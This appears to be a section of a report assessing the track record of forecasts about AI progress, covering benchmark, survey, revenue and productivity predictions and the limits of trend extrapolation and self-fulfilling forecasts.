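Even updated forecasts were sometimes too late. In 2022 a Metaculus user, qumeric, asked about the equivalent programming contest in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. In December 2024 the Metaculus median was January 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to June 2027. The question resolved as of 3 February 2025, the date of a paper in which OpenAI reported that its o3 model had achieved a gold-level score on the previous year's problems. A question that required success in a live contest would have stayed open longer.

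A forecast can also look accurate because people made it too late to be useful. When the question that Barnett (2021) posted about the MATH benchmark closed at the start of 2025, the community was predicting a best score of 95%, and the actual best was 94.8%. By then anyone could look up the leading models' scores. In August 2021, when the record was 6.9%, forecasters expected about 52% in 2025. Many researchers found that startlingly high, yet a Google model reached 50% in mid-2022.

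### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The surveys of AI researchers have a more mixed record. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the combined forecast gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and no robot could by then.

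Researchers seem to have decided that some of the 2016 dates were too early. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare across the surveys, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. However, the organisers kept every task in the survey, even if AI could arguably do it already. The gamma curve they fitted to the answers cannot put a date in the past, so a task that AI had already mastered would still get a future date.

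These milestones count as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to, so the first public success gives only the latest possible date. In 2023 researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2033 AI could feasibly match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student scored 90. The Putnam milestone was therefore feasible by November 2025 at the latest, and perhaps as early as 2024.

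The 2023 survey also included the harder milestone of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, "without more input from humans". Researchers expected this later than HLMI, which they forecast for 2047.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Before 2025, mathematicians had solved one. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In November 2026, about a year after they published these figures, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

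A 60% forecast did respectably on the Brier score, with a penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for a panellist who said 30%. But the score ignores how early the event happened. If an expert who said 60% thought the yearly chance of a solution would stay constant over the 15 years until one was found, their forecast implied only about a 7% chance by the end of 2026. Most experts probably expected more of the chance to come later, once AI had improved, which would make the early date even more surprising.

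LEAP's wording covers a proof that AI either finds alone or contributes to substantially. The 2023 researcher survey is stricter, so whether its milestone has also been reached depends on how much people guided the work. A question about who receives the prize money would still be open, because the Clay institute's rules require a published solution and a wait of at least two years.

### LiveCodeBench and METR's time horizons

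LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming problems. LEAP's median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. Later problem sets may be harder, but the question counts the highest score, so the answer for 2026 cannot fall below 33%.

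The forecast for 2030 apparently came true within weeks, when GPT-5.2 solved five problems in the set. A reader of the institute's post noticed that the set contained only 15. When panellists answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in twenty. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if only one model had been tested, but companies test many models and only the best result counts. The experts underestimated progress, though probably by less than four years.

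The results for the time-horizon forecasts are not yet final. METR's measurement of 3.1 hours in May was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026, and just below the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

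A simple projection gives an earlier date than any of these. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. At that rate, reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months, which gives a date of September 2027. Starting from the May measurement gives early 2027.

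### A capability that may already have existed

In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological risk, biology experts and superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. Most forecasters did not expect AI to do this before 2030. But when researchers ran the test, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, appeared to have reached that level already.

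Someone who gets good written advice may still fail in a laboratory, so the test result does not show that the risk had risen fivefold. But the experts' own answers imply that they should have been more worried in 2025 than they were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes a similar mistake in a separate survey. The survey's median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and the company did raise it. Many of those forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with basic training, which is what happened.

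### The 2025 forecasting survey

Epoch AI's figures come from a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the LEAP panel.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
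| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

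The benchmark forecasts were good, with one overestimate and one serious underestimate. They were also somewhat easier to make than the starting values suggest, because about two-thirds of the ranked participants answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have scored higher.

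Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from Epoch's figure, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because forecasters did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report made a similar error for 2025, predicting that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, but it doubled to about $3 billion.

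The same people's forecasts of public attention to AI were far too high. They expected the share to grow about fivefold. The question was demanding, since someone who worries about AI may still think that prices or immigration matter more, but the forecasters knew its wording and the starting value.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act on their own. Forecasters gave increases in these a 60% and a 65% chance, and both happened. Together with the 30% for biological and similar risks, this gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three. (OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.)

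Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made errors in the same directions on most of these subjects. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the results support both groups about equally. This undermines what AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* presents as a naive reading, that good benchmark forecasts from people whose median date was 2030 mean HLMI is on track for 2030.

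In April 2025, the project's staff also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They later estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Many public predictions were further off. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, although people who expect little to happen seldom publish predictions.

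The 2026 edition of the survey closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026. Its questions run to the end of the year, so no final scores exist yet.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest overestimate comes from an experiment in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists expected 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, and even afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

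This was a small trial of people who had little to learn from AI about their own projects, and the tools have improved since. METR ran another trial in late 2025 and found that programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that required them to do some tasks without it.

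In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had doubled the value of their work and expected that gain to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The trial measured speed rather than value and involved different people, but scoring the 2027 forecast by asking the same workers how productive they feel may still only repeat the mistake of overestimating how much AI helps. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group.

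### Could a trend line do better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing will change, and extend the current trend. The choice of questions helped both rules, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The educated members of the public did far worse than the experts or the superforecasters, scoring about level with the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

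The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. Extending the past trend is therefore a reasonable option for an organiser with little money, who should at least show forecasters the trend line before they answer. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated Cybench partly because they failed to extend the existing trend.

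But forecasters who extend a trend have to choose which line to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves by how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of models that reason at length before they answer. A straight line through the earlier data would have given forecasts that were too low.

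The choice of line is much easier once the answer is known. After the olympiad result, a LessWrong post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, worked through the following steps:

1. The best public model could do software tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% success.
2. It had come out three months earlier, and laboratories are about six months ahead of what they release, which makes nine months of progress.
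3. Time horizons in mathematics double every three months, so nine months gives three doublings, or 160 minutes.
4. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold was not unlikely.

With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months instead of three, step 3 gives 49 minutes, and the same method predicts failure. The three-month figure was defensible, because progress had recently been faster and answers in mathematics are easy to check. But a forecaster in 2022 could not have known that figure, and METR had not yet published any time horizons to extrapolate from.

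### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament was also meant to show whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about catastrophe than less accurate forecasters. So far, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 have all been close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor people who are worried can therefore claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

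This does not establish that forecasting skill is unrelated to having the right view of the risk. A score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which makes any real connection harder to detect. Suppose true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with views about AI risk but accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which a study with 169 participants would miss about half the time.

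Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and being right about something like carbon capture is weak evidence that someone understands AI risk. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't be why they underestimated AI. For example, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

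AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected, so it is reasonable for people to raise their estimates of the danger if those estimates were low because they expected slow progress. But most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100. Their doubts were about what would happen after that, and faster progress makes that dispute come sooner but does not settle it. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts on AI 9%.

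### Why good benchmark forecasts can mislead

A forecaster can predict a model's test score correctly and still be wrong about what it means, partly because scores can rise for reasons other than ability. Sarma and colleagues describe a study in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Someone who predicted GPT-4's MMLU score was right whether the model understood the subjects or remembered the test, but the difference would matter a lot to an employer who relied on the score.

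Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback, whereas an AI laboratory has many projects running at once and millions of lines of code. A model can therefore beat the human experts' score on RE-Bench without being able to run a laboratory's research.

Even a useful system takes time to change the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research on Denmark that found almost no effect of chatbots on the labour market up to early 2024. They compare this with electricity, which took decades to raise measured productivity because factories had to reorganise first. Forecasters also have less data on economic effects than on benchmarks, so they have no good trend to extend. This can make them too cautious as well as too bold, as the revenue result shows. Companies can pay for AI long before anyone can measure whether it has made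 them more productive.

When forecasters answer separate questions about AI progress and its effects, as in the March 2026 working paper on AI's economic effects, readers can later tell whether a mistake was about AI or the economy.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry then used it to plan, and Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not match its pace. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI may work in the same way, since an early date attracts money and talented people. Trend extrapolation may succeed partly because companies treat the trend as a target.

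Warnings can do the opposite. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts, and that each percentage point in the official forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would lower the risk to 10%, making the forecast too high. A forecast of 10% would lower the risk only to 15%, making the forecast too low. The only accurate forecast is 13.3%, which would lower the risk to 20% − 13.3%/2, or 13.3%.

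The forecast of 20% would be more useful to publish than 13.3% because it led to the lowest risk, although it would earn a worse expected score. A forecaster who wants to be both honest and useful can give two probabilities, one for the case where governments act and one for the case where they do not. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because policymakers can use them to see what difference a decision would make. But only one of the two conditions will come about, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.
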